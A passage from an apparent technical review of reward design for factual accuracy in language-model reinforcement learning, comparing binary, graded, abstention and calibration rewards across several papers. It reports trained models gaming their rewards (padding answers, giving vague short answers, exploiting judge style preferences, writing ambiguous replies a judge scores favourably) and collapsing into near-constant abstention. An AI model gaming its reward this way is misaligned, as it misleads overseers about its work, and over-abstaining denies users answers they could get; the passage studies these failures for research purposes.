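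| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the best accuracy figures but the worst win rate, because the model padded its answers with general facts. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose precision and relevance for their main model, which wrote 23% more true claims than the original model and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

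These results are the strongest evidence for partial credit, and they weaken the comparison in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The VeriScore reward in that paper appears to have been the share of claims that were correct, with no relevance term. It is therefore most like the precision-only reward in the table, which also made answers less useful. The binary reward may have beaten only a form of partial credit that was already known to be easy to exploit. The two papers' headline figures can't show which kind of reward is better, because the papers use different starting models and test sets. An independent attempt to reproduce the gains from a precision-and-detail reward has also failed.

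The most successful reward in the table was only partly graded. Its relevance term adds either 0.1 or nothing, depending on a single yes-or-no judgment of the whole answer.

### When every answer fails

A binary reward gives the policy nothing to learn from when every answer in a group contains an error. If a model writes an error-free answer 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers will contain none. That share falls to 66% when the model's error-free rate is 5%, and to 6% when the rate is 30%.

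This could have been a serious problem for Binary RAR, since most claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were false or unsupported before training. The lenient standard of evidence probably helped, because nearly all the early biographies would have failed if the reward had required support for every claim. Prompts from real conversations also include many questions that are easier to answer without a mistake.

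Binary labels are also awkward for offline methods. Chen and colleagues didn't use Binary RAR for supervised fine-tuning or DPO because having only two possible rewards made it inefficient for collecting training data.

### Short answers and lost variety

An all-or-nothing reward also favors short answers, because every extra claim is another chance to fail. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with 3 claims is then error-free 73% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. If the reference model writes the two lengths equally often, 86% of its error-free answers are short, so a policy that gave only error-free answers, in the same proportions, would give short answers 86% of the time instead of 50%. Partial credit based on the share of true claims would not favor short answers in this example, because that share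 averages 90% at both lengths.

In an ablation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with β at 0.001 learned to write brief, uninformative answers, which lowered both its hallucination rate and its AlpacaEval win rate. This contradicts their plain-language summary for ICML, where they write that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". Raising β to 0.003 prevented the uninformative answers. Their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and kept its win rate, so the safe value seems to vary between models, and a developer would have to find it by testing.

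Dymetman describes a related problem. Without a KL penalty, every policy that gives only correct answers gets the maximum reward, even if it gives the same answer every time. Among these policies, a KL penalty favors what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the others scaled up. But the penalty is small when β is small. If a policy always gives one correct answer, to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million, its penalty is 13.8β, or about 0.014 when β is 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

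A real network may also be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 possible sequences valid. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it has no direct access to the first token when it generates the last. With β = 0.2, the trained policy gives 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. With β = 0.1, it gives 97% to one of them. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six valid sequences whose middle token differs from the other two.

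This is a toy example, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction for real models, not a theorem. The collapse also isn't a strong argument for partial credit, because claim precision has the same tie among error-free answers. If a graded reward has a single highest-scoring answer, a model that maximizes it without a KL penalty will give that answer every time. Losing variety matters little for a question with one right answer, but a model would be less useful if it included the same few safe facts in every biography of a person.

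### Combining the two rewards

Several methods use an all-or-nothing score for one part of the task and partial credit for another. *Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization* (FSPO), from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), adds the average factuality of the model's reasoning steps to a reward for a correct final answer, so the policy still receives a useful signal when every final answer in a group is wrong. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines factuality with a preference reward model's score, a format check and a penalty for excessive length.

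*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an all-or-nothing reward, in which a long answer earns 1 only if the reference material supports every claim. The answer then loses up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text and up to 0.2 more for giving little information. Training uses no KL penalty.

After training, 73% of Qwen3-4B's answers to LongFact, a set of open-ended factual prompts, contained no unsupported claims, up from 38%. However, the average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7, and the number of true claims, estimated by multiplying by claim precision, fell from about 20.3 to 14.3. The penalty for thin answers may have been too small to prevent this. If each claim has a 98% chance of passing, an answer with 20 claims gets an average reward of 0.67. An answer with 5 claims gets 0.90,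 or 0.70 after the full penalty for giving little information, so cutting three-quarters of the claims still raises the average reward.

*FARCA* (Fact-Aligned Reliability-Aware Credit Assignment; Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds partial credit for individual claims. The final answer earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A verifier also gives each claim in the model's reasoning a score $s$ from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported). To estimate how far to trust this score, the method removes the most relevant sentence of evidence and checks the claim again. A large change suggests that the verdict depended on the evidence, so the claim gets a weight $w$ closer to 1. The total reward combines the final-answer reward, the average of $w s$ over the claims, and a score for correct formatting.

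The method then changes the advantage for the words that express each claim. If the whole answer has advantage $A$, those words get

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,s\,|A|$$

For example, if a good answer with advantage 1 contains a false claim with $s = -0.8$ and $w = 0.7$, the words of that claim get a combined advantage of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-0.8) = -0.26$. Training then makes the claim less likely and most of the rest of the answer more likely.

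Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each kind of reward and averaged its scores over four hallucination tests. The model scored 23.2 when rewarded only for its final answer and format, 25.4 with FARCA, and 20.0 with FSPO, so adding partial credit can make a model better or worse.

Looking for the most likely error requires fewer checks than verifying every claim. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic model picks out likely errors in a biography, and an external validator checks only those. The critic trains alongside the policy and gets better at finding mistakes.

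### Which experiments isolate grading

Binary RAR and VeriScore differ in more than whether they give partial credit. They also check different units and apply different standards of evidence. Chen and colleagues tested three intermediate versions:

| Reward | Unit checked | Grounds for failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | each claim | evidence doesn't support it | share of claims that pass |
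| Conflict-only VeriScore | each claim | evidence contradicts it | share of claims that pass |
| Binary VeriScore | each claim | evidence doesn't support it | 0 or 1, with a cut-off at a share of 0.5 |
| Rating-based RAR | whole answer | evidence contradicts it | 0 to 10 |
| Binary RAR | whole answer | evidence contradicts it | 0 or 1 |

Binary VeriScore differs from VeriScore only in turning the score into a pass or fail, and it still made the model's answers less useful, so a two-level reward is not enough on its own to prevent this. However, its cut-off of 0.5 is much looser than an all-or-nothing rule, because an answer can pass with four false claims out of ten. Conflict-only VeriScore keeps partial credit but adopts Binary RAR's lenient standard of evidence, and the model exploited it by making true but less relevant statements.

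Rating-based RAR comes closest to isolating the effect of grading. It uses the same verifier and passages as Binary RAR, with almost the same instructions, but under the rating-based reward the model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. This is evidence for a binary score. However, the instructions define the rating as the verifier's confidence that the answer contains no error. One clear contradiction means a score of 3 or 4 however many claims the answer makes, so an answer with nine true claims out of ten would get about 3 or 4, not 9. The test therefore compares a yes-or-no verdict with a confidence rating and doesn't show what would happen with partial credit.

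The unit of checking can itself affect a judge's accuracy. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained one judge to score whole answers and another to label each sentence. The whole-answer judge correctly identified the worst of several answers to the same question 32.2% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the sentence-level judge. Scoring a long answer as a whole may therefore miss errors that checking each sentence would catch, though this difference is small.

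Xie and colleagues tested the effect of graded scores for single claims by rounding each verifier score to −1, 0 or +1 and changing nothing else. The average on the four hallucination tests fell from 25.4 to 24.9, so finer scores helped slightly, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. Spreading each claim's signal over its whole sentence lowered the average to 24.4, so where the signal was placed mattered more than how finely it was graded. Both the rounded and unrounded versions gave partial credit for the reasoning, because an answer's factuality reward was an average over its claims.

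The cleanest test of grading used general reward models rather than ones built to judge factual accuracy. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such models give different scores to equally good answers, and that the policy learns to optimize for these differences. In one example, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who wasn't a winner there that year.

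One method runs the reward model several times with a few of its internal units randomly switched off, to estimate how noisy each score is. It then groups answers whose scores are probably too close to distinguish and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. The reward model stays the same, so the only change is how finely the reward separates answers.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on instructions and mathematics. Grouped rewards did clearly better in 10 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none. With one reward model, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 under grouped rewards because one of three runs failed, but the runs varied too much for the difference to be significant.

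Another experiment used a reward model that mostly favored following instructions but also slightly favored hedging. With raw scores, the policy eventually filled its answers with the word "possibly" and followed instructions less well. Grouped rewards largely prevented this.

These results support making rewards coarser, but not necessarily reducing them to two levels. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried splitting the scores at the median, so that half the answers to each prompt passed. They measured how well each kind of score separated good answers from bad ones while giving equally good answers the same score. For the first of their reward models, the result was 64.0 for the median split, 70.8 for raw scores and 74.9 for grouped scores. The median split did worse than raw scores for all four models. But the median is a poor threshold for truth, because half the answers pass even when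 all of them are false.

None of these experiments compares a policy trained on the share of supported claims with one trained on whether every claim is supported, while keeping the checker, evidence and relevance term the same. The advantage of Binary RAR could therefore come from its all-or-nothing score, its lenient standard of evidence, or its evaluation of the answer as a whole.

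## Credit for "I don't know" and for stated confidence

If "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, an unsure model loses nothing by guessing. A developer can change this by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer, or by asking the model to state its confidence and scoring that confidence against whether the answer was correct.

### When guessing pays

Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best answer is right. With a 0/1 reward for correctness, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model does better by guessing even when $p$ is 1%.

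Kalai and colleagues prove this for any set of beliefs about the answer. Abstaining always scores 0, while at least one of the finitely many plausible answers is correct, so some answer must have a positive chance of scoring 1. The proof assumes that a correct answer exists. If a question has none, guessing and abstaining both score 0, and the reward still gives the model no reason to abstain.

A penalty $L$ for wrong answers changes the comparison. Answering now earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, and abstaining still earns 0, so the model should answer only if

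$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for correct, abstaining and wrong, $L$ is 1 and the threshold is one half. To get a threshold of $t$, a developer sets $L = t/(1-t)$, which is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that produces a threshold of two thirds. The version published in *Nature* uses 3.)

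*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, also describes an equivalent scheme in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention $t$ and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty version. GRPO computes the same advantages from both because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

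Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward based on retrieved documents, gives 1 both to correct answers and to "I don't know". That puts $t$ at 1, so answering never earns more than abstaining, and earns less unless the model is certain. The KL penalty keeps the model answering. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 70% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. The ideal policy with a small β drops the wrong answers and keeps the 2:1 ratio of correct answers to abstentions, so it answers correctly 67% of the time and abstains 33%. But the incentive to keep answering is weak, since with β at 0.001, a policy that always abstained would score only about 0.001 less than the ideal policy.

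Kalai and colleagues focus mostly on tests, because developers use test scores to choose between models, training data and methods. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains.

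They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, and tried this on SimpleQA with four models from late 2025. They also tested a way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, with no scoring rule in the prompt, this method cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the method raised the scores of all four models at every penalty tested for wrong answers. This included a penalty of zero, where the prompt told the model always to guess and the method picked the better of its two answers.

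The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Three-way rewards in TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used the +1, 0, −1 reward to train models. They ran GRPO on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a binary reward, which gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

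The table shows averages over the four test sets for Llama-3.1-8B without retrieved documents. The last two columns are computed from the others.

| Training | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate | Correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% |
| Imitating reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 24.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37.3% |
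| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| RLKF | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 36.7% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |

Hallucination here means the share of all questions answered wrongly. With the binary reward, accuracy was highest and the model never abstained. The three-way reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 points compared with the binary one and cut wrong answers by two thirds. The drop in accuracy was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 22.7% before training, 28.6% with the binary reward and 18.6% with the three-way reward.

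R-Tuning teaches a model to abstain by having it imitate reference answers. In this version, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was correct, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". The resulting model abstained nearly as often as TruthRL but was right on only 37.3% of the questions it answered, about the same as before training. It also abstained unnecessarily in other subjects. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it abstained on 91.3% of problems and its accuracy was 2.4%, compared with 83.0% before training and 84.6% for TruthRL.

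RLHF and RLKF are the baselines trained on preferences. RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback) ranks correct, abstaining and wrong responses according to what the model seems to know, and did much better than RLHF. Both ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model and more wrong answers than TruthRL.

Wei and colleagues also tried DPO, this time with retrieved documents. If all 256 sampled answers to a question were wrong, they ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. For every other question, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. The average hallucination rate was 51.1% after DPO and 18.8% after TruthRL. Repeating DPO with new pairs lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

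Ranked labels did worse here, but ranking itself may not be the reason, because the pairs left out much of what the three-way reward contains. A question the model answered correctly only once in 256 attempts counted as known, so none of its pairs included "I don't know". TruthRL, with a threshold of one half, would teach the model to abstain on that question. The DPO runs were also offline, or nearly so, while TruthRL was online.

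Wei and colleagues compare methods by accuracy minus hallucination rate, which equals the average of the three-way reward. A model that always abstained would score 0, higher than every row in the table except TruthRL, which scored 10.5. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four test sets, even TruthRL scored −7.7.

The choice of score also affects which abstention reward looks best. Wei and colleagues tried three, using CRAG with retrieved documents. If abstaining earns $a$, answering is worthwhile when $2p - 1 > a$, which gives the thresholds in the second column:

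| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate | Accuracy minus hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

The paper concludes that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining is best. But if the test also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The more useful finding is that raising the reward made the model more cautious, as the formula predicts.

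### What a single group teaches

GRPO compares answers within a group, so whether abstention gains or loses depends on the other answers. Suppose a group of $G$ answers has $k$ correct and $w$ wrong, and the rest abstain. The mean reward is $(k-w)/G$, and the advantage of an abstention is

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0 - (k-w)/G}{\text{std}} = \frac{w-k}{G \cdot \text{std}}$$

Abstentions get a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. For example, if eight responses include two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Correct answers then get an advantage of 1.51, abstentions 0.30 and wrong answers −0.90. With four correct answers and two wrong ones, abstentions get −0.30.

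Wei and colleagues instead call a group "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one correct answer, and say that such groups penalize abstaining. The example with two correct answers and four wrong ones is a counterexample. They measured a fall in abstention over training across these groups taken together, but it could still have risen in some of them.

The formula also makes more sense than its description. It favors abstention exactly when fewer than half of a group's attempted answers are right, so it applies a threshold of one half to each group's small sample.

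### Collapse into constant abstention

The same arithmetic can lead to too much abstention early in training, when a model gets most questions wrong. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sampled a group of eight answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Among the groups that provided a training signal about abstaining, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Every such group pushes the model towards "I don't know". As the model abstains more, it attempts fewer answers and has fewer chances to find the right one.

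Llama abstained on 100% of questions in one run with a batch size of 64 on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. All rewards were then equal, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped. With larger batches, accuracy still dropped early but the model didn't collapse, and the three-way model in the paper's main comparison abstained on 53.6% of questions.

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with a rule-based one, and accuracy fell to zero while the model abstained on about 96% of questions. A rule can reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference. The policy then gets the same reward as for a wrong answer, so a verifier that is too strict pushes it towards abstaining.

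KARL, short for Knowledge-Boundary-Aware Reinforcement Learning, uses a reward that depends on the whole group:

- If at least one of the eight answers is correct, correct answers earn +1, and both abstentions and wrong answers earn −1.
- If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1.

After GRPO's normalization, this is the same as the binary reward in groups with a correct answer and the same as the three-way reward in groups without one. The advantages for two groups of eight are:

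| Group | Response | Binary | Three-way | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 2 abstaining, 4 wrong | Correct | 1.73 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| | Abstaining | −0.58 | 0.30 | −0.58 |
| | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| 2 abstaining, 6 wrong | Abstaining | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

This reward alone doesn't remove the early bias, because it still favors abstention in groups with no correct answer. So Gao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain binary reward, under which a group with no correct answer has no effect, and the other half use the KARL reward. In the second, all questions use the KARL reward.

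The mixture of rewards affects both accuracy and abstention. Llama answered 36.0% of NaturalQuestions correctly with only the KARL reward throughout, compared with 42.7% with the full method. With only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again, because GRPO can't reinforce a response that the policy no longer produces.

On NaturalQuestions, the shares of correct, abstaining and wrong responses were:

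| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / abstaining / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / abstaining / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 9.3 / 87.4 / 3.3 |
| RLKF | 28.7 / 30.7 / 40.6 | 24.9 / 43.2 / 31.9 |
| Binary | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Three-way | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

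Training with KARL gave both models more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than they had before training. KARL's advantage over the three-way reward is less clear. For Llama, KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers but also 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a correct one. For Qwen, that threshold is about 0.75, so the three-way reward is better if the penalty and the credit are equal. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first using a "reliability" score that is lower for models that abstain a lot.

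The KARL reward also encourages guessing on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, a group of eight answers will contain at least one correct answer 57% of the time, and in each of those groups abstaining earns the same penalty as a wrong answer. The reward is therefore a poor fit for users who want to hear "I don't know" unless the model is probably right.

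Any three-way reward needs some hard training questions and a firm rule for what counts as an abstention. When Gao and colleagues trained only on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the final model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and was wrong on 51.0%. When a language model judge sorted responses into all three categories, the policy learned to write ambiguous responses, which the judge could classify as correct if they contained the right answer and as uncertain if they didn't. Gao and colleagues therefore searched for phrases such as "I don't know" first and sent only the remaining responses to the judge.

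### Grading the confidence

A three-way reward trains the model to use one confidence threshold for answering, but users need different thresholds. Someone may want the model's best guess when settling a bet but not when checking a drug dose. If the model states a probability with each answer, users can choose their own threshold.

Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues presented in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trains a model to do this. The truth label stays binary. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

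$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

An answer given with full confidence ($c = 1$) scores 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.2 scores −0.04.

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward and its derivative are

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dc} = 2p(1-c) - 2(1-p)c = 2(p-c)$$

The derivative is positive when $c$ is below $p$ and negative when $c$ is above it, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. If $p$ is 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.45 for 0.5, and 0.40 for 1. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The squared error is the Brier score, which has long been used to grade weather forecasts.

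By itself, a proper scoring rule only rewards a model for stating accurately how likely its answer is to be correct. Wei and colleagues list two related methods, SaySelf and RewardingDoubt. SaySelf's reward is $1 - 2(z-c)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. RewardingDoubt's is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Both rewards are highest on average when $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, but a model can get the maximum from either by giving an answer it knows is false with a confidence of 0.

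RLCR avoids this because of the extra $z$. With the best choice of $c$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model always maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer. Adding $z$ to the logarithmic score wouldn't solve the problem. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would then earn at best −0.30 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately false answer given with zero confidence.

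There is also an exact link between RLCR and the abstention threshold. Suppose a user picks a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1, reads the answer if $c$ is above $t$, and otherwise treats it as an abstention. Score the result by the abstention-credit scheme, with 1 for correct, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for wrong. Averaging over all thresholds gives

$$\int_0^c z\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = cz + \frac{1-c^2}{2} = \frac{1 + z - (c-z)^2}{2}$$

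That equals (RLCR reward + 1) / 2, so training with RLCR is the same as training for every abstention threshold at once, with equal weight on each.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence score. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model had an accuracy of about 62% and a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63% and 0.37 for ordinary training on correctness alone. Calibration also improved on question sets outside the training data.

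*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies proper scoring rules to what Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration, which means answering only when the chance of being right exceeds whatever threshold is stated, and otherwise abstaining. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style problems, the gain in the ratio of correct to wrong answers, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which does not test mathematics, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers.

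Wei and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated model will say false things about questions beyond its knowledge if it always answers. Its stated confidence helps only if the user, or a program acting for the user, takes it into account.

### Willingness to answer and knowledge

One objection to all these methods is that they change a model's knowledge less than its willingness to answer, and the figures largely support this. Without retrieved documents, the Llama model trained with TruthRL gave slightly fewer correct answers than the untrained model (31.0% against 32.1%), so the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions. The 4-billion-parameter model that was well calibrated on SimpleQA still had poor accuracy there.

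Changing how willing a model is to answer isn't trivial, however. If the untrained Llama had skipped questions at random until it abstained as often as TruthRL, it would still have been right on about 38% of those it answered, whereas TruthRL was right on 60%. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the binary model was wrong nearly every time. The training must have drawn on some internal signal of which answers were doubtful.

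A tester can separate a model's knowledge from its tendency to abstain by making it answer every question. Kalai and colleagues in effect did this when they told existing models that only correct answers would get credit. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46%, while Gemini 3 Pro, which hardly ever abstained, stayed at 71%. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini. Accuracy without this instruction had therefore understated the cautious models' knowledge.

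Among the training methods, Binary RAR passed such a test, since its model was about as accurate as before training when prompts required an answer. RLCR's model never abstains, so it is in effect always tested this way, and it was about a point less accurate than a model given ordinary training. Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues report no such test for their abstaining models.

 

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, from 55.8% to 39.0%, while abstentions rose from 0.3% to 57.0%. Because the experiments had no forced-answer test, we can't tell how much of the drop came from Llama declining questions it could still have answered correctly.

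The binary reward provides the best evidence that training can do more than change a model's willingness to answer. It raised Llama's accuracy on BioASQ by ten points, to 66.0%. The untrained model had abstained on only 0.3% of the questions, so extra guessing can't explain the gain. The training set was 19,200 search queries on general subjects, which can't have taught the model much biomedicine. More likely, the model learned to give correct answers on the first try when it could previously recall the facts only some of the time.

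## Whether the gains survive independent testing

The teams that invented these methods reported most of the gains described so far. Each team chose its own starting model, questions and judge, so their figures are hard to compare. In 2026, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five of the methods, first as the original papers describe them and then on one shared model with shared tests. They did not fully reproduce any of the published results, and no method substantially improved the shared model.

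### The five methods and their labels

Three of the methods appear above: FLAME, FactAlign, and the reward for precision, detail and relevance from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short questions with reference answers.

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) train models that reason at length before answering. They use GRPO to increase the sum of three rewards. The first is +1 or −1 for formatting. The second is +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The third is the share of the reasoning's factual claims that a knowledge base supports. Under the second reward, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right gets $3p - 1$ on average, so abstaining gets more whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

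*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first asks the model each training question six times. It classes a question as known if at least one answer is right, and the model as honest about it if all six answers mean the same thing. These two labels give four possible states, and the prompt includes the one that applies. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus an adjustment between −2 and +2 that depends on the state. *FAITH* trains the model on this reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older online method. A second model then corrects the trained model's answers using retrieved passages.

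| Method | Labels | Training |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | ranked pairs, made from claim precision | offline, DPO |
| FactAlign | binary marks on answers and sentences | offline, KTO |
| KnowRL | three-way for the answer, graded for the reasoning | online, GRPO |
| FactGRPO | graded, plus a yes/no judgment of relevance | online, a revised GRPO |
| FAITH | binary, plus a bonus for the question's state | online, PPO |

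In theory, FAITH trains on a binary label, even though its bonus looks like a finer grade. The method fixes the state before training, so every answer to the same question gets the same bonus, and adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change the ideal policy.

### Rebuilding the methods as published

Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at its full size of 70 billion parameters. They had to replace its reward models, which its authors never released. The FActScores for biographies were:

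| Training of Llama-2-70B | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| The same, then standard DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 |
| FLAME's supervised stage | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| The same, then FLAME's DPO | 47.9 | 54.2 |

FLAME still beats the standard pipeline, by 2.6 points instead of 5.6, but its DPO stage lowers the score in both columns. At this size, the pairs ranked by factuality seem to have limited the accuracy lost in preference training without making the model more accurate than it was after the supervised stage. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not reproduce. A judge preferred its answers to the standard model's 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%, though the substituted reward models and a newer judge may explain part of the gap.

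FactAlign's released model, built on Llama-3-8B, scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. When Amatya and colleagues trained a Gemma model themselves, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, whereas the original paper reports a gain of 24.8. They left out the general preference data that the original training included. The original paper also reports a small loss without that data, so the sentence and answer labels may not be enough by themselves.

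The released KnowRL model's score on SimpleQA rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, slightly more than the published rise from 1.92% to 4.56%. These percentages count only the questions a model attempted. Before training, the model attempted about 449 of 500 questions and got 9 right. Afterwards, it attempted 35 and got 2 right.

KnowRL's training was also sensitive to its settings. Four runs that used the learning rate in the released code, or skipped the initial supervised stage, ended with the model abstaining 97–100% of the time. With the supervised stage and the paper's lower learning rate, it abstained only 0.2% of the time during training. Because of a formatting error, the code also extracted 5.3 facts per response from the reasoning instead of 11.8, but fixing the error did not prevent the near-total abstention.

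FactGRPO's rebuilt version raised claim precision on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a rise from 25.9% to 47.1% reported in the original. The number of supported claims fell slightly instead of rising. This run used 400 training steps, about a tenth as many as the original, and updated only a small set of added weights, so it can't show what full training would do.

In the rebuilt model, FAITH's PPO stage added 0.33 points of precision on questions classed as known, compared with 1.20 in the matching published test. The rebuilt model almost never abstained, although 17–56% of the questions in each test set were classed as unknown. An abstention earns no more reward than a wrong answer under the FAITH paper's formula, because it doesn't match the reference answer.

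### One model, one set of tests

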